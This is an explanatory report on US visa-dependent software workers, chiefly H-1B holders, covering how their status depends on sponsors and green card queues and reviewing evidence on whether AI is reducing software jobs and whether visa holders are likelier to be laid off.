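# AI-driven software job losses and workers whose visas depend on their jobs

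## Who are visa-dependent software workers, and why does their right to stay depend on a job?

Visa-dependent software workers are foreign programmers, engineers and analysts whose legal right to stay in a country depends on keeping a particular job or employer. In the United States, most of them hold H-1B status, a temporary permission for jobs that need a specialised degree. Companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software. If that leaves fewer software jobs, these workers could lose their right to stay in the country as well as their salaries.

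Suppose a software company in Texas lays off two engineers who do the same work for the same pay and get the same severance. One is a US citizen, who can claim unemployment insurance, turn down a bad offer, drive for a delivery app or live on savings while she retrains. The other is from India and holds H-1B status. He may stay for a grace period, currently up to 60 days, and in that time he has to find an employer willing to sponsor him, change to another status or leave the country. He can't drive for a delivery app in the meantime, because his permission to work covers only the job he has just lost. If his wife and children live with him as his dependants, their permission to stay ends when his does.

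### Visa, status and sponsor

The Indian engineer loses his status, though people often call the whole arrangement a "visa." *The H-1B Visa for Specialty Occupation Workers* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes a visa as permission to travel to the United States and apply for admission. An officer at the airport then decides whether to let the person in. Status is the legal permission a person holds once inside the country. An engineer can live and work for years with an expired visa stamp, as long as his status is good and he doesn't need to re-enter the country. He can also lose his status some weeks after a layoff while his stamp is valid for another two years. Many H-1B workers never visited a consulate to start the job. In fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), about half of the approvals for initial employment went to people already in the country on another status,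 mostly foreign students.

A worker ordinarily cannot apply for H-1B status alone. Instead, an employer, called the sponsor, petitions the government for the worker, whose status is then tied to that employer. The sponsor first files a form with the Department of Labor, promising to pay at least the local going rate for the occupation, or what it pays similar staff if that is higher. It also promises that the hire will not worsen conditions for other employees, that there is no strike at the workplace, and that it has notified existing staff. Once the form is certified, the sponsor petitions U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) for one specific person, with evidence that the job normally requires a degree and that the person has the right one. According to the Congressional Research Service, fees for a first petition range from $960 to $7,380.

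USCIS approves a particular person for a particular job, and only the employer that promised the wages and conditions has to provide them. The right to stay depends on the job mainly because no employer is bound by those promises once the job ends.

In 2000, Congress made it easier for H-1B workers to change jobs with a rule known as portability, which lets them start with a new employer once that employer has properly filed a petition, without waiting for the decision. They can still move only to an employer that will sponsor them. *H-1B petitions by Indian firms drop, US Tech Dominate FY2025 approvals*, in New India Abroad, reported 68,167 approvals in fiscal 2025 for H-1B workers moving to a new employer, about one approval in six.

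Three other statuses are common in software, and portability does not extend to them.

| Status | Who holds it | Longest stay | Moving to a new employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Workers in jobs that need a specialised degree | Six years, longer for some people waiting for a green card | Can start once the new employer files |
| L-1 | Staff whom a multinational transfers from an office abroad | Five years for specialists, seven for managers | Needs a different status, unless the new employer belongs to the same corporate group |
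| TN | Canadian and Mexican citizens in professions listed in a trade agreement | Three years at a time, with no overall limit | Needs a new approval first |
| O-1 | People with a record of extraordinary ability | Up to three years, then renewals with no overall limit | Needs a new approval first |

Foreign graduates of US universities can also work for a limited time on their student status, under Optional Practical Training (OPT).

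### The cap and the six-year limit

Congress caps the number of people who can enter the H-1B system each year at 65,000, plus 20,000 with a master's degree or higher from a US university. Universities and nonprofit or government research bodies are exempt. Employers first used up the cap in fiscal 1997, as demand from technology companies grew, so Congress raised it in steps to 195,000 for fiscal 2001 to 2003. The cap went back to 65,000 in fiscal 2004 and has stayed there.

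Employers have exhausted the H-1B cap every year since then, according to the National Foundation for American Policy's *H-1B Petitions and Denial Rates For FY 2025* (2025), so USCIS selects workers by lottery. For fiscal 2025, employers entered about 442,000 people, and more than 300,000 of them were not selected. In September 2025, the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers entering from abroad. Since February 2026, USCIS has weighted the lottery by wage level, giving the best-paid jobs four entries each and the worst-paid one.

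The cap counts a person once. Extensions and changes of employer do not use up another place, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reminded its clients. This matters a good deal after a layoff: the Indian engineer needs a new sponsor but does not have to win the lottery again. (A programmer who loses a job at a university is worse off. The cap never counted her, so she has to go through the lottery to join a software company.)

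USCIS grants H-1B status for up to three years and can renew it for three more. After six years, the worker ordinarily has to spend a year abroad before starting again. The main exception is for workers waiting for a green card (US permanent residence). A green card ends the worker's dependence on a sponsor. If the employer began the green card process at least a year earlier, the worker can get extensions of one year at a time. If USCIS has approved the employer's green card petition and the worker is waiting only because of the annual limit for their country, each extension can last three years.

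### The green card queue

A software engineer's usual route to a green card also starts with the employer. The employer has to recruit for the job, ask the Department of Labor to certify that it found no qualified US worker, and then petition USCIS. The date it applied to the Department of Labor sets the worker's place in the queue. The department certified 138,093 of these applications in fiscal 2025 and had another 157,669 pending at the end of the year, according to its *PERM Selected Statistics FY2025 Q4*. Software developers were by far the largest occupation, with 31,415 certifications.

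The delay comes afterwards, because the law provides only about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and lets people from any one country have roughly 7% of them, or about 9,800. In EB-2, the category for jobs that need an advanced degree, one country's share is only around 2,800 a year. The certifications for software developers in a single year are three times one country's allowance across all categories. Not all of those developers are Indian, and Indians can also receive places that other countries leave unused, so their position is somewhat better than this comparison suggests, but it is still very bad. IANS (2026), an Indian news agency, reported from USCIS data that Indians hold about 91% of the approved EB-2 petitions still waiting for a visa number.

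In October 2025 the State Department was issuing EB-2 green cards to people born in India who had joined the queue before April 2013, a wait of more than twelve years. The wait for someone who joins today may be different, depending on how many people are ahead, how many give up and whether Congress changes the limits. The queue is based on country of birth rather than citizenship, so an engineer born in Hyderabad who later became a Canadian citizen generally waits in the Indian queue.

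An Indian engineer who gets H-1B status at 27 and joins the green card queue at 29 would reach the six-year limit at 33. If the wait is twelve years, she would get her green card at 41, after three more three-year extensions, each requiring a sponsor. If she loses her job before then, she can usually keep her place in the queue, provided USCIS had approved the old employer's petition, but her new employer normally has to repeat the certification and the petition.

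In fiscal 2024, Indian-born workers received 79% of H-1B approvals for continuing employment, which covers extensions, amendments and changes of employer, according to USCIS figures reported by IANS (2026). They received 71% of all approvals. Subtracting continuing approvals from the total gives them about 57% of approvals for new employment. Indians therefore make up a much larger share of the people who stay on H-1B status than of those who enter it. The obvious explanation is the green card queue created by the per-country limit, though a preference for staying in the same kind of job could contribute.

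A fee exemption gives another sign of how many workers are in the green card queue. Employers pay no training fee when they request a second or later extension for the same worker. A first petition and one extension normally cover six years, so most people on a second extension are probably past the limit and in the queue. In *Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), its report to Congress on H-1B petitions, USCIS counted 76,490 of these exempt approvals, nearly a quarter of the total it gave for the year. The count is rough because some of these workers will have had earlier approvals that ran for less than three years.

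Every extension also requires another decision by USCIS. Since 2024 a regulation has required officers generally to defer to an earlier approval when the employer, the worker and the facts are the same. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, which includes USCIS, proposed dropping that requirement for H-1B, L-1, O-1 and TN workers. It expects the change to affect about 208,000 petitions a year and to produce some 6,000 extra requests for evidence. Petitions with such a request have taken 64 days longer on average, IANS reported. The department argues that employers should have to prove eligibility each time. It also cited site visits that found fraud or non-compliance at about 22% of H-1B extension sites in the years with deference and about 17% in the years without. Those figures cover different years and different employers, so the gap doesn't show that deference raised the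 rate. The comment period closed on 13 November 2026, and the existing rule remains in force until the department issues a final one.

### How many people, and who they are

Published H-1B numbers mostly count petitions, but people regularly misread them as counts of workers. One worker can have several petitions if they change employers, work for two employers at once, or have the terms of their job amended. A worker in the middle of a three-year approval, however, may not appear in a given year's figures.

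Published counts of H-1B petitions approved in fiscal 2025 differ. Press accounts of USCIS data put the total at 406,348. *Indian H-1B Numbers For 2025 Remain Cons*, in the Hyderabad newspaper Deccan Chronicle, gave 283,772 approvals for Indians (69.9%) and 252,088 for computer-related jobs (62%), which fits that total. It wrongly called them new applications, when most were renewals and job changes. But USCIS's February 2026 report to Congress lists only 328,185 approvals.

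The higher figure, 406,348, looks right. The National Foundation for American Policy counted 291,542 approvals for continuing employment in fiscal 2025. If the total were 328,185, fewer than 37,000 approvals would remain for new employment, in a year when the cap alone allowed 85,000 and universities could hire outside it. The higher total leaves about 115,000, which is plausible. The report to Congress also shows only 47,821 approvals in the first quarter, down from 87,018 a year earlier, although employers filed slightly more petitions. Some decisions may be missing from the report.

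The best available estimate of the number of people in the United States in H-1B status is about 700,000, from the National Foundation for American Policy. The government's own estimate for 2019 was 583,420. Approved petitions for fiscal years 2023 to 2025 total nearly 1.2 million, which gives an idea of how far petition counts overstate the number of people. If 62% to 65% of H-1B workers in the country have computer-related jobs, as in recent approvals, they number roughly 430,000 to 455,000. That is this section's own rough calculation, and it excludes everyone on L-1, TN, O-1 or OPT.

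"Computer-related" is broader than software development. In the Department of Labor's *LCA Selected Statistics FY2025 Q4*, which covers the forms that sponsors file before petitioning, software developers account for 286,287 positions, or 31.4% of those certified. Project managers and systems engineers follow, with less than 4% each. Employers don't fill all the positions they request, and some of these are for Australians, Chileans and Singaporeans on similar statuses. Nearly a quarter of the positions were in California, followed by Texas, Washington and New York. Employers filed 8.8% fewer of these forms in the nine months to June 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026).

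The workers are young, well educated and well paid. According to the Congressional Research Service, workers on petitions approved in fiscal 2023 had a median age of 33 and median pay of $118,000. Of these workers, 71% were men and 12% were born in China, the largest group after Indians. The National Foundation for American Policy puts median pay in computer-related jobs at $125,000 in fiscal 2024. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, found that 46% of approvals from fiscal 2021 to 2024 went to people in their late twenties or early thirties with a graduate degree, a group that makes up only 3% of working-age Americans.

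Their employers are mainly large technology companies and IT services firms, which supply software staff or whole projects to other businesses. New India Abroad reported that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google topped the fiscal 2025 list of employers, while petitions from India-based companies, many of them IT services firms, fell by 37%. The fall may not last. *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* (Bickerton, 2026) reported that Infosys, one of the biggest of these firms, went from 257 approvals for new employment in fiscal 2025 to 2,088 in fiscal 2026, though that was still below its 2,489 in fiscal 2024.

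## How far is AI reducing software jobs?

Employment in US coding jobs is still growing, though more slowly than before. It has fallen steeply among the youngest developers since late 2022, and economists disagree about how much of that decline is due to AI.

AI could reduce software jobs if employers lay off programmers whose work AI now does, leave posts empty when people resign, or give it routine tasks instead of hiring beginners. Only a layoff immediately threatens the status of a visa-dependent worker who already has a sponsor. When employers don't refill posts, a laid-off worker has a harder time finding a new sponsor within the grace period. Slower entry-level hiring mostly affects new graduates, including foreign ones on OPT.

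| Channel | Records that show it | What those records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Company announcements; payroll records of people leaving | Some announced cuts never happen, and payroll records mix layoffs with resignations |
| Unfilled vacancies | Online job postings; payroll records of new hires | Employers can advertise jobs they have little intention of filling |
| Slower entry-level hiring | Payroll records that include age and occupation | Government surveys reach too few young people in each occupation to check the results closely |

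### Layoffs and the reasons employers give

The best-known count of layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US employers announce and records their stated reasons. In its *Challenger Report*, the firm counted 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October and the most for any November since 2022 (Blumenfeld, 2026). The total for the first eleven months was 692,510, down 41% from 1,170,821 in the same months of 2025.

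That fall has little to do with software. Government job cuts dropped by 92% to 23,794, a decline of roughly 270,000 and more than half of the overall fall. Retail and warehousing account for most of the rest. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts, 16% more than a year earlier and more than any other industry, although their November figure of 6,949 was down 44%.

Employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026, 28% of that month's total, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). From January through November, they cited it for 142,393 cuts, about 21% of all cuts, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

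Most of November's jump came from outside the software industry. Even if technology companies had blamed AI for all 6,949 of their cuts, two-thirds of the AI total would have come from other industries. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, named AI among its reasons for a plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Its home state, Ohio, led the country with 15,790 announced cuts, so the plan probably accounts for much of the month's AI figure.

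The most drastic AI-linked cut at a technology company in 2026 was at Block, a payments company, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February, not only programmers. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and predicted that most companies would conclude the same within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). A Chinese financial news site, 中财网, also names Snap and Atlassian among the technology companies that announced large AI-related layoffs this year (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026).

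Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also write that more than 100,000 tech workers lost their jobs in 2025, with AI a primary driver in more than half of the cases. Challenger's count implies a lower share. Through November 2025, technology companies had announced 153,536 cuts, and employers in all industries had blamed AI for 54,694. Even if every AI-related cut had been in technology, AI would have accounted for about 36% of the technology cuts.

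An employer's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused a layoff. Challenger records the reasons employers give, and nobody verifies them. An executive explaining a large cut to investors would rather talk about AI than admit to having hired too many people. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has accused tech companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen has called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for overstaffed companies. Both men have money in AI and reason not to want it blamed for unemployment, so their opinions are not much better evidence than the employers' statements.

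An employer can also cite AI truthfully and still give the wrong impression. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) brief by Neale Mahoney and co-authors, notes that some companies seem to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment. A company that dismisses 500 programmers to pay for computing power has cut those jobs because of AI, but no AI system is doing their work. An employer worried about bad publicity might instead describe an AI-driven cut as a restructuring, which would understate AI's role. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) concluded that the labour data do not support employers' claims that AI caused the cuts.

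### Hiring that did not happen

SIEPR reports that human resources executives say AI's effect on jobs appears more in merged roles and avoided hiring. Employers don't announce the hires they avoid, so researchers have to infer them from a shortfall in employment.

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 growth trend predicts (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers believe the gap comes from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. The estimate covers all white-collar work, not only software, and assumes that this work would otherwise have kept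 growing at its old pace. The researchers accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

A better method is to compare workers of the same age in different occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) does this with records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The August 2026 revision follows only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that changes in ADP's client list don't look like changes in employment. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time.

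The researchers divide occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. Those scores come mainly from OpenAI's GPT-4, which rated how much a language model could help with each task in an occupation. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. The comparison group is workers of the same age in the three least exposed groups, which include cleaners, electricians and nurses.

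Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if those occupations had grown as fast as the others. The study's headline figure of 19% is the gap between 89 and 110 as a share of 110, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

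The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure. Earlier versions of the study reported headline figures of 13% in August 2025 and 16% in the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Those two figures came from a regression that adjusts for changes at each firm, so 13%, 16% and 19% do not form a single trend.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report no sign of economy-wide job displacement from AI.

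Software developers follow the same age pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the study's main results monthly, reported in October 2026 that employment had fallen sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly among the next-youngest groups, and grown among older ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall among young developers at 20%. The median H-1B worker is 33, in an age range where the decline is modest at most.

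### Fewer hires, and fewer departures

The payroll records also show that the gap comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated hiring rates and separation rates, which count people leaving a firm for any reason. Separation rates have fallen since 2022, and for young workers they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

This is evidence against a wave of AI layoffs, but layoffs could rise even while total separations fall, because fewer people resign when few employers are hiring. Hyman and colleagues, whose work Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, measured job loss more directly using California unemployment insurance claims. They found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with college degrees. California has more H-1B positions than any other state.

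Hiring rates have fallen for older workers too, in occupations both more and less exposed to AI. An H-1B engineer is therefore probably less likely to leave a job than in 2022, but one who is laid off has to find a new sponsor while employers are hiring more slowly.

### Is AI the cause?

In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Their best evidence that AI caused some of it comes from how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its AI model, Claude, by whether users hand over a whole task or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks. An occupation one standard deviation higher on this measure had about 10% lower employment growth for that age group, about 4% lower for those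 aged 26 to 30, and almost no difference for those over 40. Heavy collaborative use of AI was not associated with a decline. It is hard to see why a general slowdown would produce that pattern.

#### Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and may simply have been correcting the excess. A 2022 tax change that stopped companies from deducting software development costs immediately may also have discouraged hiring.

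The payroll data partly support the over-hiring explanation. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. If over-hiring were the only cause, the decline should have stopped in 2022.

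When Brynjolfsson and colleagues also removed computer occupations from the data, the estimated decline shrank only slightly, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points. Removing technology firms reduced it to 16.6. These checks show that the link between AI exposure and youth employment extends beyond the tech industry. They are less useful for explaining the fall in software jobs, because we can't infer from lower employment among young bookkeepers how much of the fall among young programmers came from over-hiring. The researchers attribute the steep decline among young developers to several factors.

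#### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. SIEPR cites two papers which find that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to decline after the rate rises but before ChatGPT's release. If those findings are right, AI cannot have started the decline.

The Stanford researchers replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, they found that the most sensitive occupations, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs lost ground in both the more and the less rate-sensitive occupations. In the August revision, controlling for interest rates changed the estimated decline for the most exposed young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The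 gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

This answers the objection for most occupations, but I trust it less for software, because the sensitivity estimates predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that produce goods. They may not capture how expensive borrowing affects software companies that depend on investors' money.

When the researchers compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They accept that factors other than AI probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date is also more plausible for an effect of AI, because AI systems went from solving 4.4% of the problems on SWE-Bench, a widely used test of software engineering, in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024.

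#### Offshoring and remote work

Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in AI-exposed jobs. If a programmer can do a job from home in Texas, another programmer can probably do it from Bangalore for less money. Remote work may also discourage employers from hiring beginners, who learn less when they rarely meet their colleagues.

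When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure of remote work to the payroll data, the decline shrank only from about 18 to 15 percentage points. They found a similar pattern in occupations where people cannot easily work remotely, such as bank tellers and receptionists. The cause remains unclear for software, because most programmers can work remotely and US payroll records do not show whether AI or a programmer abroad now does the work of a lost job.

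#### Education and the limits of the sample

The most damaging objection concerns education. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of workers with a college degree in each occupation, the estimated decline fell from 18 to 9 percentage points. In the sample that follows firms only from 2021, it fell from 19 to 6 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This may be because graduates have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or graduates may do the kind of work that AI does well, since language models are good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers treat the two estimates as the ends of a range, which seems right.

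The ADP payroll sample also shows a larger gap between the most and least exposed young workers than national data do. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll records and only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, the group of industries that includes most software companies, with a gap of 23 points in the payroll records and 21 in the survey. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration.

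#### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer beginners?

The most direct test is to compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, but studies that do this conflict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI, which is evidence against blaming AI for the whole decline.

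Firms' own reports suggest small effects so far. In US Census Bureau data that SIEPR cites, only 5% of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses. Among firms that bought AI services for business use, employment grew by 10% in the two years after adoption. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this does not show that AI created those jobs.

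AI is probably a real but partial cause of the fall in entry-level software hiring since 2024. The case that it explains the fall in 2022 and 2023, or most technology layoffs, is weak. The payroll data stop in June 2026 and AI systems have continued to improve since then, so the effect could be larger now.

### Where demand has grown

Demand for some software workers has risen over the past year. Online postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations in the year to mid-2026, according to research by the job site Indeed, cited by SIEPR. Tech Times UK reported a 15% rise in US software listings, led by senior and AI-related roles. But Irwin and Brown reported that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026.

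Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience might protect workers because it teaches them things that nobody wrote down, such as why an old system breaks when someone changes it. Beginners mostly bring knowledge from textbooks and courses, which AI has also learned. AI may make experienced workers more productive and therefore more worth hiring. In the payroll data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on unwritten knowledge, though the researchers describe the evidence as suggestive.

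Higher productivity does not necessarily mean fewer jobs, because cheaper software can lead customers to order more of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a claim that Devin, an AI coding agent used at Goldman Sachs and the IT services firm Infosys, lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. If that were generally true, four in five engineers would be redundant only if the amount of software stayed the same. Infosys won many more approvals for new H-1B workers in fiscal 2026 than in the year before.

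Job postings are an imperfect guide to this demand. Generative AI makes job advertisements easier to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that employers who use it post more jobs but are less intent on filling them. A rise in postings also does not show how many of those employers would sponsor a foreign worker.

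## Are visa holders more likely than other software workers to lose their jobs?

Visa holders are probably not more likely to lose their jobs, though nobody has good figures. The most direct comparison comes from a lawsuit against Cognizant, an IT services firm, where visa holders without a current project were far less likely to lose their jobs than other staff. Political pressure on employers since 2025 may now be raising visa holders' risk.

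People often confuse this question with whether a layoff does more harm to a visa holder. An engineer on a visa can be no more likely than her colleagues to lose her job and still face much worse consequences if she does. The two questions also need different evidence. Fortune's *90% of laid-off H-1B visa holders were able to find new work* (2023) is about what happens after a layoff, so it doesn't show who is more likely to be laid off.

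No published study appears to measure layoffs by visa status. The Economic Policy Institute, in *Tech and outsourcing companies continue to exploit the H-1B visa program*, examined the tech layoffs of 2022 and early 2023 and found no source that separates visa holders from permanent residents and citizens. Reason (2022), a libertarian magazine, also found no such source during the layoffs.

Official unemployment figures don't show whether visa holders are more likely than other software workers to lose their jobs. The 2025 rate was 4.2% for people born abroad and 4.3% for people born in the United States, according to the government data in Recruiting Headlines' *BLS*. But these figures cover every occupation, and "born abroad" includes naturalised citizens and green card holders. They also leave out visa holders who lose their jobs and leave the country. The remaining evidence is indirect,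 starting with the kind of work that visa holders do.

### Occupation and seniority

Immigrants as a whole tend to work in jobs with little exposure to AI. Using 2022 data, the Pew Research Center found that 31% of foreign-born workers were in the least exposed jobs and 15% were in the most exposed, partly because many work in construction, maintenance and production.

Of the H-1B workers approved from fiscal 2021 to 2024, 49% had studied computing and another 21% some other kind of engineering, according to the Hoover Institution. Professional, scientific and technical services employed 64% of them, although that sector provides only 7.5% of U.S. private-sector jobs. Programmers rank among the workers most exposed to AI when researchers measure how much people already use it to automate the work, according to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*.

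H-1B workers are more exposed to AI than the average US worker. But the relevant comparison is with citizens who write software, and they are equally exposed. Visa holders would be worse off than those citizens only if they did more of the routine programming and testing. The published approvals don't show whether they do, because most of this work is grouped together as "computer-related".

Age probably protects visa holders somewhat. The updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a large US household survey and an exposure score that changes with each generation of AI, from chatbots to agents. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in exposed occupations fell by about 8% for each standard-deviation increase in exposure, and by about 10% among those without a college degree. Total employment stayed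 flat.

Most H-1B workers are over 30 and nearly all have degrees, so they are mostly outside the groups whose employment suffered most. But young people were affected mainly by reduced hiring, and a 38-year-old engineer who already has a job could be unaffected by that and still be laid off in a reorganisation.

### Large technology companies and IT services firms

Visa holders could also be at greater risk because of where they work. H-1B workers made up more than 15% of Meta's US staff, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Reason cited 2022 estimates from the National Foundation for American Policy of about 8% for Twitter and 4% to 5% for the payments company Stripe. If Meta and Stripe each dismissed staff at random, the share of visa holders among those dismissed would be three or four times as high at Meta. Layoffs concentrated in companies like Meta would therefore raise the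 risk for visa holders even if no manager considered visa status.

However, the best-known companies employ only a small part of the H-1B workforce. The News International's *Vance says Microsoft replaced laid-off workers with foreign hires* (2026) reported 19,178 approvals for Amazon, 6,294 for Meta and 6,258 for Microsoft in fiscal 2025. Together, these are about 8% of the national total.

IT services firms are the other big group of sponsors, and AI may well threaten them sooner. They sell programmers' time, much of it spent on routine coding, testing and support, and wages are most of their operating costs. If AI lets two engineers maintain an old bank payroll system that once needed five, the bank will want to pay for only two.

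The figures for visa holders so far show little sign that they are more likely than other software workers to lose their jobs. Kulkarni (2026) reported in *Cognizant hit by US visa crackdown* that Cognizant had 3,510 H-1B approvals by 30 June 2026, compared with 9,413 in 2020. The 2026 figure covers nine months of the fiscal year, but at the same pace the full-year total would be about half the 2020 number. AI is not the obvious cause of the drop. In 2024 Cognizant was already saying that it had spent recent years hiring more in the United States and relying less on H-1B workers (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). At Infosys, a direct competitor, approvals for new H-1B workers rose in fiscal 2026.

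Cognizant also says that AI is creating work. According to Prokerala's *US suspends Cognizant green card filings* (2026), the company announced plans in September 2026 to hire 1,500 US graduates and to expand its "Frontier" engineers and business operators to 15,000 people. It describes these roles as part of new job categories for the AI era. The Labor Department's inspector general had named the company in a visa fraud inquiry two months earlier, so it had reason to advertise its American hiring.

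A firm with large offices in India can also move an engineer back there when a US project ends. The engineer would lose the US job and visa status but would not appear in any layoff count. If AI shrinks IT services work in the United States, some visa holders may lose their US jobs this way.

Among technology companies, sponsorship is moving towards AI developers. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) compared certified H-1B applications in the second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier. Applications fell by 64% at Google, 30% at Amazon, 20% at Microsoft and 3% at Meta. They rose from 20 to 63 at OpenAI and from 10 to 59 at Anthropic, a combined increase of only 92, and from 641 to 765 at Nvidia, which makes AI chips. These are requests to employ people rather than records of dismissals, so a fall could mean less hiring, fewer renewals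 or both.

### Do employers spare visa holders?

Critics of the H-1B programme say companies that cut staff have reasons to keep their visa holders. The Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for lower immigration, makes this argument in *System Makes It More Likely US Worker Would Be Laid H1B*. It imagines a firm that must lay off one of 20 workers, ten on H-1B visas and ten from the US, who do the same job for about the same pay. If business recovers after 90 days, the firm can rehire a US worker with almost no paperwork, but rehiring an H-1B worker would require a new petition and new fees. The firm may also have to pay for a dismissed H-1B worker's flight home. On the other hand, a laid-off citizen can claim unemployment insurance, which raises the firm's costs later. The centre thinks even an unbiased employer would tend to dismiss the US worker.

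Some of the rules it lists could instead make employers more likely to lay off H-1B workers. When work is short, an employer can cut a US worker's hours or leave him unpaid between projects, but must keep paying an H-1B worker. Keeping an idle H-1B worker therefore costs the firm more than keeping an idle US worker.

Pay may matter more. In *The H-1B Wage Gap, Visa Fees, and Employer Demand*, Borjas (2026) estimated that H-1B workers earn 15% less than comparable US-born workers. The median pay for computer-related H-1B jobs is $125,000, so by that estimate a comparable US-born worker would earn about $147,000. A firm cutting costs would then save about $22,000 more a year by dismissing the US-born worker. Economists dispute the estimate. In *Revised Version of H-1B Wage Gap Paper Available*, Borjas acknowledged two written critiques and gave a revised estimate of 15.5%. Visa holders also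 find it harder to leave, which helps an employer that wants to finish a project.

#### The Economic Policy Institute count

Critics most often cite figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. It listed the 30 companies with the most H-1B approvals for new employment in fiscal 2022, leaving out employers exempt from the annual H-1B cap. It then checked Layoffs.fyi, which tracks tech layoffs from news reports, for layoffs at each company, and searched the news for companies missing from the site. Thirteen of the 30 had announced job cuts in 2022 or the first quarter of 2023.

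| Employers | H-1B approvals for new employment, fiscal 2022 | Announced layoffs, 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6,396 | 27,150 |
| Google | 1,562 | 12,000 |
| Meta | 1,546 | 21,000 |
| Microsoft | 1,008 | 10,000 |
| 13 outsourcing and consulting firms | 17,534 | 3,900, all at IBM |
| 13 other companies | 6,368 | 10,506 |
| All 30 | 34,414 | 84,556 |

The count shows that several companies cut thousands of jobs soon after bringing in new H-1B workers, but it is much weaker evidence that they kept visa holders and dismissed citizens. Much of the hiring came before the cuts, since fiscal 2022 ended in September 2022 and Meta and Amazon announced their big layoffs that November. An approval for new employment can also go to someone who already works for the company on OPT. The layoff totals cover every kind of job, and some are worldwide, such as Google's 12,000.

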